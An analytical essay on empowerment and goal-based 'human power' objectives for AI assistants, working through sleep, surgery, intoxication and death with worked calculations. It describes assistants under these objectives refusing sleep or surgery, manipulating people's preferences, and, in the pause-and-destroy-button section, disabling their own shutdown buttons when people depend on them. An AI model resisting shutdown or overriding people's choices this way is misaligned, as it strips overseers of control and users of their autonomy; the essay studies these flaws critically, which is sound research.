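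Read literally, Salge and colleagues' definition belongs in the middle column, because a sleeping brain is an internal state and the formula does not depend on internal states. Sleep and intoxication would then leave empowerment unchanged, and only paralysis and immobilization would lower it. Brain death would not lower it either, because the muscles of a brain-dead patient on a ventilator still contract when a signal reaches them, so an ideal controller could get that body out of bed. A designer who wants death to score zero in every case has to make the measure depend on the condition of the brain. Sleep and anesthesia will then also score zero over short horizons, unless the model includes more about recovery.

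The horizon can change which of two conditions lowers the score more. Suppose a person on the grid can use one arm to leave an object in any of eight places, and has no other way to do so. The arm adds three bits to their endpoint score. With a one-hour horizon, a cast on that arm lowers the score by three bits, while being asleep lowers it by the whole 5.32. With a 24-hour horizon, the cast still lowers it by three bits, but eight hours of sleep lowers it by only 1.14, so an assistant would consider a day in a cast more than twice as bad as a night's sleep.

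Whether the person can end the condition matters just as much. Someone strapped in place who can undo the buckle in two steps still has 22 of their 24 steps, and their score falls only from 10.23 to 9.98 bits. If the buckle is locked and somebody else keeps the key until tomorrow, they lose all 10.23 bits. A commenter on Cannell's essay argues that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision even if it reduces their empowerment, and gives the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The score depends on the knots and how long they hold, so a willing protester and a hostage tied the same way would get the same score.

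## When an assistant refuses a temporary loss and when it accepts one

The calculations below count sleep and anesthesia as part of the world, so a sleeping or anesthetized person scores zero while that state lasts. Whether an assistant would still agree to an operation depends on how many future moments it takes into account. A surgeon operates on a patient who can do nothing on the table because of what the patient will be able to do a month later.

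### One step at a time

A greedy assistant, like most of the simulated agents in the experiments, looks only at the score of the next state. An assistant could instead score many possible states, find the best one and plan a route to it, but Salge and Polani call this infeasible in general.

A greedy assistant whose horizon is shorter than a night will never choose to let a person sleep. Whenever it compares the two options, the person has a few bits of empowerment awake and none asleep. Growing tired doesn't change the result, because a person who can still reach a light switch has more than zero bits. The assistant would refuse an anesthetic for the same reason, however much good the operation would do.

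The result is worse in an emergency. Suppose a patient with an infected appendix will die tomorrow without surgery. Today the greedy assistant refuses to operate, because a sick patient can do more than an unconscious one. At the last possible moment, the patient will next be anesthetized if the assistant operates and dead if it doesn't. Both states score zero, so the assistant has no preference between them.

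An assistant that plans a route to the best state has the opposite fault. If it counts only the final state, it would keep a patient unconscious for a year to gain a hundredth of a bit of empowerment.

A longer horizon can make even a greedy assistant accept an operation. Suppose a person on the open grid moves at half speed, and an operation would stop them moving for eight steps and then restore full speed. The operation lowers their score on a 12-step endpoint measure from 6.41 to 5.36 bits, but raises it on a 24-step measure from 8.29 to 9.09 bits. Operating and not operating score the same at 16 steps, so the horizon has to be more than twice as long as the incapacity for the operation to raise the score.

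Such horizons require a lot of computation. With five actions available at each step, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences over ten steps and about 60 quadrillion over 24. In their warning about the horizon, Salge and Polani say their proposal is best suited to keeping a robot from obstructing people in the short term. They see nothing in the formula that rules out long-term effects, but expect that handling them in practice will require new methods.

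Salge and Polani give one example of a greedy program that lets a person take a small loss. When enemies threatened both the player and the companion in the dungeon game, the companion first saved itself and let the player take minor damage, then killed the enemies. It saved itself first because its program also gave weight to its own empowerment. Salge and Polani suspect that a robot with a long enough horizon would make the same choice for the person's sake, since it could protect the person later if it survived.

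### An operation counted in bits

An assistant that plans can add up a person's empowerment scores over time. Suppose a patient has 3 bits each week without surgery. With surgery, the patient has zero bits for the first week and 5 bits each week after that. Over T weeks, the totals are 3T without surgery and 5(T − 1) with it. They are equal when T is 2.5, so the assistant agrees to the operation only if it counts more than two and a half weeks.

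If the patient has a 1% chance of dying in surgery, the second total becomes 0.99 × 5(T − 1), because a dead patient scores zero in every later week.

| Weeks counted | No surgery | Surgery | Surgery with 1% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 30 | 45 | 44.55 |

The risk moves the break-even point only slightly, from 2.50 to 2.54 weeks, or about a quarter of a day. The assistant refuses even the safe operation if it counts two weeks, and accepts even the risky one if it counts three.

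The assistant accepts a higher risk of death when it counts more weeks. Over three weeks, it would accept a risk of up to 10%. Over ten weeks the limit is 33%, and it approaches 40% as the number of weeks grows. The operation in this example raises the patient's options from 8 to 32, a large gain, but few surgeons would offer it to an otherwise stable patient if two in five died. The measure gives death too little weight, as it does in the gambles that double a person's outcomes. Planning over more weeks corrects the assistant's excessive avoidance of anesthesia but does not change the weight given to death.

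### When to go to bed

Sleep is an operation that everyone needs again the next day. For a simple model, let a person's alertness give them 4 bits on waking and fall by 0.2 bits for each hour awake. Eight hours of sleep, at zero bits, restore it fully. If the person stays up for t hours, the total for one cycle of waking and sleeping is 4t − 0.1t² bits, and the cycle lasts t + 8 hours. The average is therefore

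(4t − 0.1t²) / (t + 8) bits per hour

Setting the derivative to zero gives t² + 16t = 320, so the best t is about 11.6 hours.

| Hours awake | Length of cycle | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 hours | 1.60 bits |
| 11.6 | 19.6 hours | 1.68 bits |
| 16 | 24 hours | 1.60 bits |
| 20 | 28 hours | 1.43 bits |

The last row describes the greedy assistant, which keeps the person up until their alertness has fallen to zero and sleep can no longer lower their score. The planning assistant sends the person to bed when their current score falls to the long-run average of 1.68 bits, because each further hour awake would score below that average. An ordinary day with 16 waking hours gets within 5% of the best average, so the planning assistant would have only a weak reason to change it.

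The exact bedtime depends on how the model represents sleep. If each hour of sleep restored 0.4 bits, eight hours would still make up for a 16-hour day, but short naps would now be better than one long sleep. An assistant using this model would therefore put people to bed and wake them repeatedly, day and night. Two hours awake followed by one asleep would average 2.53 bits, compared with 1.60 for the ordinary day, and shorter naps would raise the average further, towards 2.67.

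If an extra hour in bed restores nothing, it delays everything after it by an hour, and a person on the best schedule loses about 1.7 bits. A person who keeps to a 24-hour day and a fixed bedtime loses only the last and sleepiest hour of the evening, which is 0.9 bits. In both cases the assistant has a reason to wake the person.

### Counting later bits for less

Instead of counting a fixed number of weeks, an assistant can give later moments less weight. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, build this into their measure. Their assistant maximizes the expected value of

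Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ), summed over all future steps t

Here Aₜ is the person's action at step t, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The discount factor γ, between zero and one, appears twice. It determines how far off that random time tends to be, about ten steps on average when γ is 0.9. It also makes the person's influence at later steps count for less.

Myers and colleagues calculate this from the person's actual behavior, so it measures effective rather than potential empowerment. They chose the effective measure partly because an assistant can observe what people do, but not what an ideal controller would do in their place.

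This choice also removes the question of whether a sleeping brain belongs to the agent or the world. The mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's action, and there is no uncertainty about what a sound sleeper will do next, so each hour of sleep adds zero. For the same reason, an hour of lying awake and perfectly still adds zero, as does an hour on a production line where the worker never varies a movement.

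How much a night's sleep lowers the total depends on γ. For someone who would otherwise have the same score every hour, sleeping for the next eight hours removes 1 − γ⁸ of the total, which is 57% if γ is 0.9 per hour and 7.7% if it is 0.99. Immediate death removes 100% in both cases, so the measure distinguishes death from sleep at both values, but less sharply at 0.9.

Discounting also changes which operations the assistant accepts. Suppose a patient has 3 bits of empowerment per step before surgery, zero during it and 5 afterwards. An operation lasting one step is worthwhile only if 5γ > 3, so the discount factor γ must be above 0.6. A 1% risk of death raises this threshold to 0.606. Without that risk, an assistant with γ at 0.9 accepts an operation that incapacitates the patient for four steps but refuses one that takes five. If each step is an hour, it refuses a five-hour operation that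 would benefit the patient for fifty years, because it gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few days. With γ at 0.99, it would accept an operation of up to 50 hours.

The same discounting delays sleep in the alertness model. An assistant with γ = 0.9 per hour keeps the person up for about 14.6 hours, compared with 11.6 for the patient planner and 20 for the greedy one.

Myers and colleagues tested whether an assistant does better when it plans ahead, though not on anything like sleep. Their assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way on a grid, or fetches ingredients in a cooking game. In an additional test, they trained the assistant with γ set to zero, so that it took the most empowering action at each step, and it did far worse than with γ at 0.9. They did not test the method on real people.

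They also prove that, for γ close to one, their measure guarantees a minimum for the average reward a person achieves. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the person could reach any state given unlimited time. The second assumption is reasonable for a sleeping person but false for a dead one.

### A tunnel with an apple at the end

Planning doesn't help if the assistant measures each moment too narrowly. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) puts two agents on a small grid, a leader that has learned to fetch an apple and an assistant that doesn't know about the apple. The assistant earns its reward by increasing the leader's "choice", measured as either the number of cells the leader could be in after n steps or the entropy of its position at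 that time. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that in a deterministic world the entropy version equals the mutual information in the empowerment formula, if the leader's own behavior replaces the best possible distribution over actions.

In one scenario the apple lies at the end of a narrow dead-end tunnel, and the leader can get it without help if the assistant keeps out of the way. When the discount factor was high and the horizon was long, the assistant moved to a distant cell and stayed there. When the horizon was short instead, it stayed in the tunnel entrance to keep the leader out of a place where the leader would have little choice.

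*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* attributes this failure to a short planning horizon, but the assistant that blocked the tunnel did take later steps into account. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and the blocking happened at 0.7, where the assistant gave weight to the leader's later choice as well as its present choice. The score itself measured choice only a few steps ahead, so a plan built on it treats a tunnel as a loss to prevent. Similarly, an assistant that planned a week ahead but scored a sleeper's choice over only the next hour would have a reason to offer coffee in the evening, unless its model included what sleep restores.

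The longest horizon tested, 12 steps, was in effect unlimited on such a small grid. The leader can get from the tunnel to any open cell in that many steps, so being in the tunnel no longer lowers its score, while a blocked entrance takes cells away. That probably explains why the assistant keeps the tunnel open at a long horizon. The assistant still gives the apple no value. It lets the leader through because the trip doesn't lower the leader's score, whereas the surgical patient's assistant accepts a real loss in exchange for more bits later.

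A longer horizon did not help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method with every horizon from one to twelve steps, and added a second scenario in which the assistant had to hold a door open for the leader. The method opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the tunnel clear only with horizons of one or two, so only the two-step horizon worked in both scenarios. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's.

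Sometimes a person needs an assistant to cut short a period of little choice. In another of their games, an apple can be picked only when two agents stand beside it, and a leader waiting for its partner has little choice. An assistant trained to increase the leader's choice helped it collect about as many apples as one trained directly to help collect apples. Joining the leader ends its wait and lets it get the apple, whereas waking a sleeper restores choice but takes away the benefit of the sleep.

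### Losses that earn nothing back

An assistant that plans ahead will accept a temporary incapacity if the person later gains enough bits of empowerment to make up for the loss. It will accept necessary surgery and most of a night's sleep, but much of what people do with their free time never makes up for the empowerment lost.

The drunk person on the open grid, for example, loses 0.67 bits per move, or 2.7 bits over an evening of four hourly moves, and gains nothing the next morning to make up for it. Sedation at the dentist also brings no later gain if a local anesthetic would allow the same treatment, and a patient with 3 bits loses all 3 during an hour of sedation. A frightened patient might cancel without sedation, in which case the benefit of being treated would make up for the loss. But an ideal controller is never frightened, so the assistant has to predict the patient's real behavior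 to recognize this benefit.

Some rest and pleasure can make a person more capable later, through better health, closer friendships or a clearer head, and a good model would include those effects. But the assistant would then tolerate a lie-in only as far as it made the person more capable afterwards. A critic in one online discussion pointed out that an assistant of this kind prefers maximum empowerment to anything less, so it objects even when a person chooses to be slightly less powerful, not only when their empowerment would fall to zero.

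*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* asks whether such an AI would try to make people less interested in drugs, video games, socializing and other "potential time sinks", and answers "Yes and no". Cannell thinks that much of what people enjoy builds their abilities, so fun in moderation may do little to reduce their empowerment. He also expects the AI to find doing hard work itself easier than changing people. But he grants that using clever words to steer people towards greater future empowerment would be an easy early step, and believes that changes to their minds would probably be in their long-term interest. People who value rest for its own sake may find that less reassuring.

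Myers and colleagues give the higher-stakes example of having a child. A couple who do so give up many options, including some choices of where to go on vacation, yet nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. It would be strange to make the decision depend on options the parents might gain decades later.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, extends the complaint that such an AI would never want people to use up their power. Using it up means choosing to have less later, and the AI always wants people to be powerful later. Byrnes adds that the AI would also prefer people not to want to do so. If a person likes lying in, for example, the AI's easiest solution might be to stop them liking it.

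In replies in the same essay, Cannell compares this to the conflict people already feel between saving and spending, and suggests giving the AI a target date. If it maximizes people's empowerment in 2048, how they use that empowerment in 2049 won't affect its objective. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the problem he raised. It would also remove most of the penalty on temporary incapacity, because a nap or an anesthetic in 2047 wouldn't reduce empowerment in 2048 unless it had a lasting effect. But as the date approached, the assistant would start objecting to naps again, and after that date its objective would give it no reason to protect anyone.

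Cannell's fuller proposal replaces the single date with a continuous schedule that combines his earlier suggestions of a human-like discount rate and learned human values for the short term. The assistant would then accept a lie-in because the person wants it, and empowerment would matter only for the more distant future. Byrnes welcomes the addition but suspects that the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful if the model of people's wishes were good enough.

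### Fences, drugs and sockets

People also accept permanent limits on what they can do. In an online discussion of AI that empowers humanity, one participant listed some that seemed worth keeping: fences that stop people falling off stairs, restrictions on selling dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that don't expose live wires. Each protection removes an option, such as jumping off the stairs, so an AI devoted to empowerment might remove the protection.

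A defender of the idea replied that these are trade-offs within empowerment. Death and disability take away far more power than a fence does. Addiction is also very disempowering, so someone who commits never to use an addictive drug may gain power in the long run. On this view, the critic was measuring empowerment over too short a time.

The critic answered that the defense needs a model of human irrationality, because perfectly rational people would not make simple, avoidable mistakes and would need no protection from them. The critic also thought that working out which human choices are mistakes is most of the problem of aligning AI.

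The critic has a point about bans on addictive drugs. Suppose a person has 32 options in each period, or 5 bits, and one of them is to take an addictive drug. A ban leaves 31 options, or 4.95 bits. If addiction would reduce the person to 3 bits, the ban raises the expected score when their chance of becoming addicted without it is above 2.3%. An ideal controller has no chance of becoming addicted, because it can always avoid the drug. An assistant that plans for an ideal controller would therefore lift the ban, however far ahead it looks. It would keep the fence and the safe socket, because people can fall or touch a socket by accident even when their decisions are perfect.

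The defender's last reply was that the AI doesn't need to model irrationality. A small child doesn't understand what the fence is for, so the AI should calculate the child's empowerment using its own better model of the world instead of the child's. It should put up the fence where it predicts that the child would otherwise die or be disabled.

That works if the assistant's model includes how the child behaves. To predict a fall, the assistant must expect the child to walk off the edge by mistake, as well as know the height of the stairs and the hardness of the floor. So it can still score each state as if an ideal controller were in charge, but it needs a realistic forecast of which states the person will get into. It could use such a forecast to justify a stair gate for a toddler, and the same calculation could justify a lock on an adult's liquor cabinet.

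## Measures based on the goals a person can reach

The measure itself can also include a forecast of how a person will really behave. Goal-based power does this, scoring a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure of this kind as an AI assistant's whole objective. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived most of the formulas from axioms and changed some of the conditions. Neither paper discusses sleep or anesthesia, though the 2025 paper has an example about a coma.

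### From one goal to the assistant's objective

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. The assistant doesn't try to guess which goal the person has. Instead, it uses a model of how the person would behave under each possible goal. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s already meets g, and otherwise γₕ × the average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′

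If the world reaches a final state that doesn't meet g, the capability is zero. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by γₕ for every step it takes. With γₕ at 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over goals

Someone who can immediately reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power, the same as their empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than one, which favors reliable outcomes. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit on either measure. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, their empowerment is still one bit, because one can always tell from the result which toss they chose. But their individual power, with ζ =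 2, is log₂ (4 × ¼), or zero.

The next formula combines people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)), summed over people

The last one combines moments and averages over what might happen:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ], with the inner sum over future steps t

The assistant then chooses actions at random, but strongly favors those that lead to a high L.

| Parameter | What a larger value does | Value in the 2025 experiment |
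|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Makes distant goals count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ | Favors goals the person can reach reliably | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the people with least power | 1 |
| γᵣ | Makes power at later times count for more | 0.99 |
| η | Favors steady power over time | 1.1 |
| ρ | Makes the assistant avoid uncertainty | 1 |
| βᵣ | Makes the assistant choose the best action more often | 5 |

The logarithm and the condition ζ > 1 in these formulas follow from seven requirements on individual power, one of which is that adding an unreachable goal leaves that power unchanged. The discount γₕ is less firmly determined by the axioms. Heitzig and Potham call it a pragmatic choice, the simplest form that fits them.

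With ξ = 1, no amount of power given to one other person who also has one bit can offset taking a person's last bit. A patient who can control only an eyelid is therefore much better protected than under an assistant that adds up people's bits.

### How much a night's sleep costs

Suppose a person falls asleep for k steps, and all their goals can wait. Every goal they haven't yet met is now k steps further away, so its capability is multiplied by γₕ^k. Individual power therefore falls by

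kζ log₂ (1/γₕ) bits

With γₕ = 0.99, ζ = 2 and one-hour steps, eight hours of unconsciousness reduces the person's power by 0.23 bits, whether they started with three bits or twenty. Endpoint empowerment over the same eight hours would fall to zero. Goal-based power does not, because it covers the time until the person reaches each goal and so has no horizon that could end before they wake up.

Goals that the person has already met keep their full value. In the 2026 version there is always at least one, because every state must meet at least one possible goal, a condition called coverage. Being asleep can be a goal, which a sleeping person has already met. In the table below, the person's present state meets one goal, and they could reach 31 others as soon as they were awake.

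| Time until waking | Individual power |
|---|---|
| Already awake | 5.00 bits |
| 8 hours | 4.78 |
| 1 day | 4.33 |
| 1 week | 1.04 |
| 30 days | 0.00002 |
| Never | 0 |

A night's sleep is clearly different from death here, but a month in a coma isn't, because the discount is 1% an hour. At 1% a year, a night would lower this person's score by about 0.00003 bits and a month by about 0.002. Keeping γₕ at 0.99 but shortening the steps to one minute would have the opposite effect, reducing a sleeping person's score to 0.003 bits.

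Some goals can be reached only at certain times. A person who sleeps through an eclipse loses the chance to see it, and if an eighth of their goals expire overnight, their score falls by a further 0.19 bits. But an assistant that kept a person awake would put the goal of being asleep out of reach. For someone with 32 goals, this lowers the score by 0.05 bits, which is less than the 0.23 bits lost by sleeping, so a greedy assistant would still offer coffee to keep them awake.

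The measure does make a greedy assistant, one that looks only at the next state, accept surgery. The patient in the earlier example has 3 bits each week without an operation, or 5 bits a week after one week of incapacity. The patient's capabilities on the operating table include what they will be able to do afterwards, delayed by one week. With γₕ = 0.99 per week, the unconscious patient scores 4.97 bits, so the assistant operates. If the patient will otherwise die, the choice is between 4.97 bits and zero, whereas short-horizon empowerment is zero in both cases.

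These results do not hold if the modeler ignores everything that happens after a certain point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of the measure in which each interaction lasts a fixed number of steps and no goal counts as met at the start. If a person sleeps through the whole interaction and all their goals require them to act, every capability is zero. The score is then log₂ 0, or minus infinity, the same as if they had died.

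### Drunkenness and recoverable mistakes

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, a person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, unlike an ideal controller. When the person reasons, the probability that they choose an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is how well they expect the action to serve their goal. With a high β they nearly always choose the action with the highest value, and with β = 0 they choose at random. β can depend on the person's condition, so the assistant has a reason to keep people in states where they think clearly.

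Suppose a person has k options, each leading irreversibly to a different goal. If they always reason, they pick the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Individual power is log₂ k plus ζ times the logarithm of that probability. It is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The values of β below are illustrative, with ζ = 2.

| Condition | β | Chance of the right choice among eight | Score with eight options | Best number of options |
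|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 5 | 95% | 2.87 bits | 147 |
| Drunk | 2 | 51% | 1.08 bits | 6 |

With an ideal controller, both people would have 3 bits. An assistant using goal-based power would prefer to remove two of the drunk person's eight options, although this would raise the person's score by less than 0.02 bits.

The assistant might also check the person's orders. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the assistant has to do one of two tasks and decides in advance how many times to ask for confirmation. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99, then under the 2026 formula the assistant asks once before acting. (Under the 2025 formula it asks twice, because that paper discounts the delay slightly differently.) Under the 2026 formula, it would obey at once if the person made mistakes 1% of the time, and ask twice if they made them 30% of the time. At 50%,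 it would again obey at once, because asking can't help when the answers are random.

These penalties are large because the choices are irreversible. If a drunk person's mistakes can be undone and they will be sober in eight hours, they can still reach their goals the next day. Their score then falls by no more than it would if they slept for those eight hours, as long as the model of their behavior predicts they will try again. The measure therefore gives the assistant a much stronger reason to stop someone from selling their house while drunk than to stop them from drinking.

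The result depends on the designer's choice of β, which has to represent every way people fail to act on their goals. If grief lowers β, the assistant has the same reason to shorten a person's grief as to sober someone up.

### Death and goals that come true anyway

Coverage also means the score can't be negative. The present state always meets some goal, so the sum is at least one and its logarithm is at least zero. A dead person who can reach no other goal scores exactly zero bits. The coma example in the 2025 paper gives the same result, because someone in a permanent coma can reach only the goal of staying alive.

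Without coverage, a death can bring a person's score to minus infinity, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version. This is harmless in their comparison of measures, but it would leave the assistant unable to rank realistic plans. A score of minus infinity adds an infinite penalty to the sum over people, so any plan with any chance of a death has an L of minus infinity, and every realistic plan has such a chance.

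A dead person scores zero only if nothing else they might have wanted comes true. Capability measures whether a goal will be met, even if it would be met without the person's help. Suppose a woman's possible goals included seven things that will soon happen anyway, such as the opening of a bridge. Together with the goal that her present state meets, that makes eight, so she has about 3 bits after her death. An assistant could raise her score further by bringing about more of the things she might have wanted.

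An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests treating every state of the world as a goal, which avoids having to choose a list of goals. This would make the problem worse, because if the world runs predictably after someone's death, each new state counts as another goal reached. With γₕ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the dead person's score approaches 5.65 bits as the number of remaining steps grows. If each step instead leads at random to one of two new states, the score approaches 0.97 bits.

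These points would disappear if the list included only goals about the person's own condition, such as where they are standing, but a living person would then get no credit for being able to write a will. The points would also disappear if no course of events could meet more than one goal on the list. What happens after a person's death doesn't depend on which goal they would have pursued, so the probabilities of meeting the different goals would then add up to no more than one, and the score couldn't be above zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that goals exclude one another for their main result, and the 2025 paper recommends a form of this assumption. However, such goals don't satisfy coverage, so the score can be negative. If four final outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is −2 bits.

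### Uneven power over time

The formula that combines scores from different moments determines how strongly the assistant reacts to a low score. In the simplest case, with one person and ξ, η and ρ equal to one, each step adds a penalty of 2^(−I). The penalty is 1 when I is zero bits and 1/8 when I is 3 bits.

Suppose a modeler scores a sleeping person at zero bits and a waking one at 3 bits, perhaps because the model of their goals covers only the next hour. Ignoring the discount γᵣ, eight hours asleep add 8 to the day's penalty and 16 hours awake add 2, so sleep makes up 80% of the total. Waking the person an hour early would reduce the penalty by 0.875, as much as doubling their options for 14 waking hours. If the modeler instead scores sleep as a delay, the same eight hours add 1.1, or 35% of the total, which is slightly more than sleep's share of the day.

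The penalty also makes the assistant less willing to agree to surgery. If the patient in the earlier example scores zero during the week of the operation, the assistant agrees only if it counts more than 10.3 weeks, compared with 2.5 when it added up bits. It also refuses the operation if the risk of death is above 9.7%, however many weeks it counts. When it added up bits, this limit approached 40%.

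Under this measure, the assistant no longer accepts the high risks of death that empowerment leads it to accept. The highest risk it accepts for doubling a person's options from one million to two million falls from 4.8% to about one in two million. But the assistant is also much more overprotective, as the table shows. The table gives a dead person a score of zero and treats each outcome as a goal the person can reach for certain.

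| Outcomes available | Risk of death removed | Worth giving up under empowerment | Worth giving up under goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4 | 49 |
| 100 | 10% | 36 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 129,000 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | about 749,000 | 999,990 |

An assistant that would cut someone's options from a million to 100 to remove a 1% risk might never let them cross a road.

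If η is above one, it also matters whether people are incapacitated at the same time. For example, a couple might each score 3 bits awake and zero asleep. With η = 1.1, their penalty for the day is 20.6 if they sleep at the same time and 20.0 if they sleep in shifts, so the assistant would slightly prefer shifts. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the assistant combines each person's power over time before combining the results across people. Apart from discounting, it would then not matter who slept when.

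### Who stays in the count

Suppose one person has 3 bits and another has 0 bits. Their total is −log₂ (1/8 + 1), or −0.17 bits. If the assistant stops counting the second person, the total rises to 3 bits, although nobody is better off.

Leaving anyone out of the count raises the combined score, because each person adds a positive penalty. Two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one of them dies and the assistant stops counting them, the score rises to 3. An assistant that counted only living people would therefore gain from every death, and one that counted only people who respond to it would gain whenever someone fell asleep. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers the score from 2 to 1.42, so the assistant would have a reason to discourage couples from having children.

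Heitzig and Potham's model avoids the gain from death because the dead remain on its fixed list of people. They expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise in larger settings. Keeping the dead on the list can also greatly weaken the assistant's preference for actions that give the living more options. The assistant chooses among its actions in proportion to 2 raised to the power of βᵣ times the expected score. With βᵣ = 5 and one living person on the list, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action that doubles this person's options from 8 to 16 as one that leaves them unchanged. If the list also includes ten dead people with zero bits each, doubling the options adds only 0.009 bits to the total, and the assistant is just 1.03 times as likely to choose it.

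The measure's aversion to inequality doesn't always help the person with less power, either. If an assistant can save only one of two people from a fire, a slow walker with 3 bits or someone with 6, the total is higher if it saves the person with 6. The difference is 0.15 bits, whereas it would be 3 bits if the assistant added up people's scores.

### Pills and pause buttons

In the 2025 paper's coma example, the assistant can give a person a pill that causes a coma or withhold it. Having the pill adds a goal, because the person might want to be in a coma, but taking it permanently removes all the others. With 100 other goals and γᵣ = 0.99, the assistant gives the person the pill only if the chance that they take it at any given step is below about one in a million.

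The same calculation gives a much higher limit for a pill that causes eight hours of sleep. With one-hour steps, and with sleep scored as a delay, the assistant provides the pill if the chance that the person takes it in a given waking hour is below about 1.5%. This is about 15,000 times the limit for permanent incapacity. A chance of 1.5% an hour means taking a pill about once every 66 waking hours, so the assistant would refuse the pill to somebody who takes one every night. A better model would include the benefits of sleep, which could reverse that decision.

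Heitzig and Potham's most detailed comparison of temporary and permanent incapacity is about the assistant itself. The assistant has a pause button, which the person can also use to restart it, and a destroy button. It can disable either button. The person can reach y goals with the assistant's help and x without it. Each working button adds a goal, because the person might want to press it. The assistant expects the person to have it paused with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

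In most cases, the assistant leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause deprives the person of its help for a while, but destruction does so permanently. With y = 100, x = 90 and γᵣ = 0.99, it allows pausing if p is below about 1/11, provided that q isn't negligible. It allows its own destruction only if that is very unlikely. With p at 1% and q at 0.1%, the person would have to be able to reach at least 92 of the 100 goals without it. (The 2026 proof describes x and y as bits, but its algebra treats them as numbers of goals, as in the 2025 paper.)

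The more a person depends on the assistant, the stronger its incentive to avoid being paused. When p and q are both 1%, the assistant in the 2026 equations disables both buttons if the person could reach fewer than about 49 of the 100 goals without it. The 2025 paper gives a threshold of about one goal, but its equation seems to leave out the chance that the person destroys the assistant while it is running. The higher threshold is worrying because an assistant that made itself useful enough would have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

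Salge and Polani's robot would avoid even a brief shutdown, but Heitzig and Potham's assistant accepts a pause because its own incapacity matters only insofar as it affects the person.

### A key, a door and a robot that moves aside

The 2025 paper tests the measure in one small simulation. A person on a grid wants to reach a green square, but a locked door they can't open blocks the way. The robot has no information about the green square and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

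The robot learns in two phases. It first learns a model of how the person would try to reach each cell, assuming that the person expects the robot to take the worst action still open to it. This assumption gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, since ruling out bad actions lets the person plan with more confidence. The robot then learns which of its own actions raise the person's long-term power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved aside so the person could walk through.

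The robot therefore learned a plan of several steps without knowing the person's goal. But Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with a robot that maximizes empowerment. Opening the door would also increase empowerment, since the person could then reach more cells. Nobody in the simulation dies, sleeps or gets hurt, so the simulation doesn't test any of the results about incapacity.

### How goal-based power limits empowerment, and the reverse

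Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

B(s) ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

B(s) is a lower bound on empowerment, calculated from individual power. It is zero when individual power is zero or less, and rises to log₂ N when the person can reach all N goals with certainty. If someone reliably reaches whichever goal they choose, the outcome shows which goal they chose. Their goal can affect events only through their actions, so the actions must carry at least that much information, and empowerment is the most they could carry. The proof assumes that no course of events meets two goals and that no goal is met at the start.

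A person whose empowerment is zero over some period therefore can't have individual power above zero over the same period. Measuring goals instead of outcomes doesn't raise a sleeping person's score above zero if both measures stop before the person wakes.

High empowerment doesn't guarantee any individual power. In one of the paper's examples, a person might want to enter any of four rooms. One robot policy keeps the doors shut but lets the person operate seven switches that are irrelevant to their goals. Over three steps, this gives 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't enter any room. Another policy disables the switches and opens the doors, which gives 3.70 bits and lets the person enter whichever room they want. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, and could similarly give a bedridden patient a panel of colored lights instead of a way to call a nurse.

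Goal revelation can also be high when the person achieves nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that delivers each of two goals 90% of the time, and then swap the outcomes. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Suppose a paralyzed person's brain implant moved a cursor left when they meant right. Their empowerment wouldn't change, because an ideal controller would reverse every command, but their individual power would drop until they learned to do the same.

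Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was also a goal. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation was 0.50 and the minimum B was 0.27. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because only B has to be lower than empowerment. The same state was best by both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of the environments, and by both goal revelation and B in 42%. These figures probably overstate how often the measures would agree in practice, since the simulation had no useless switches or swapped outcomes.

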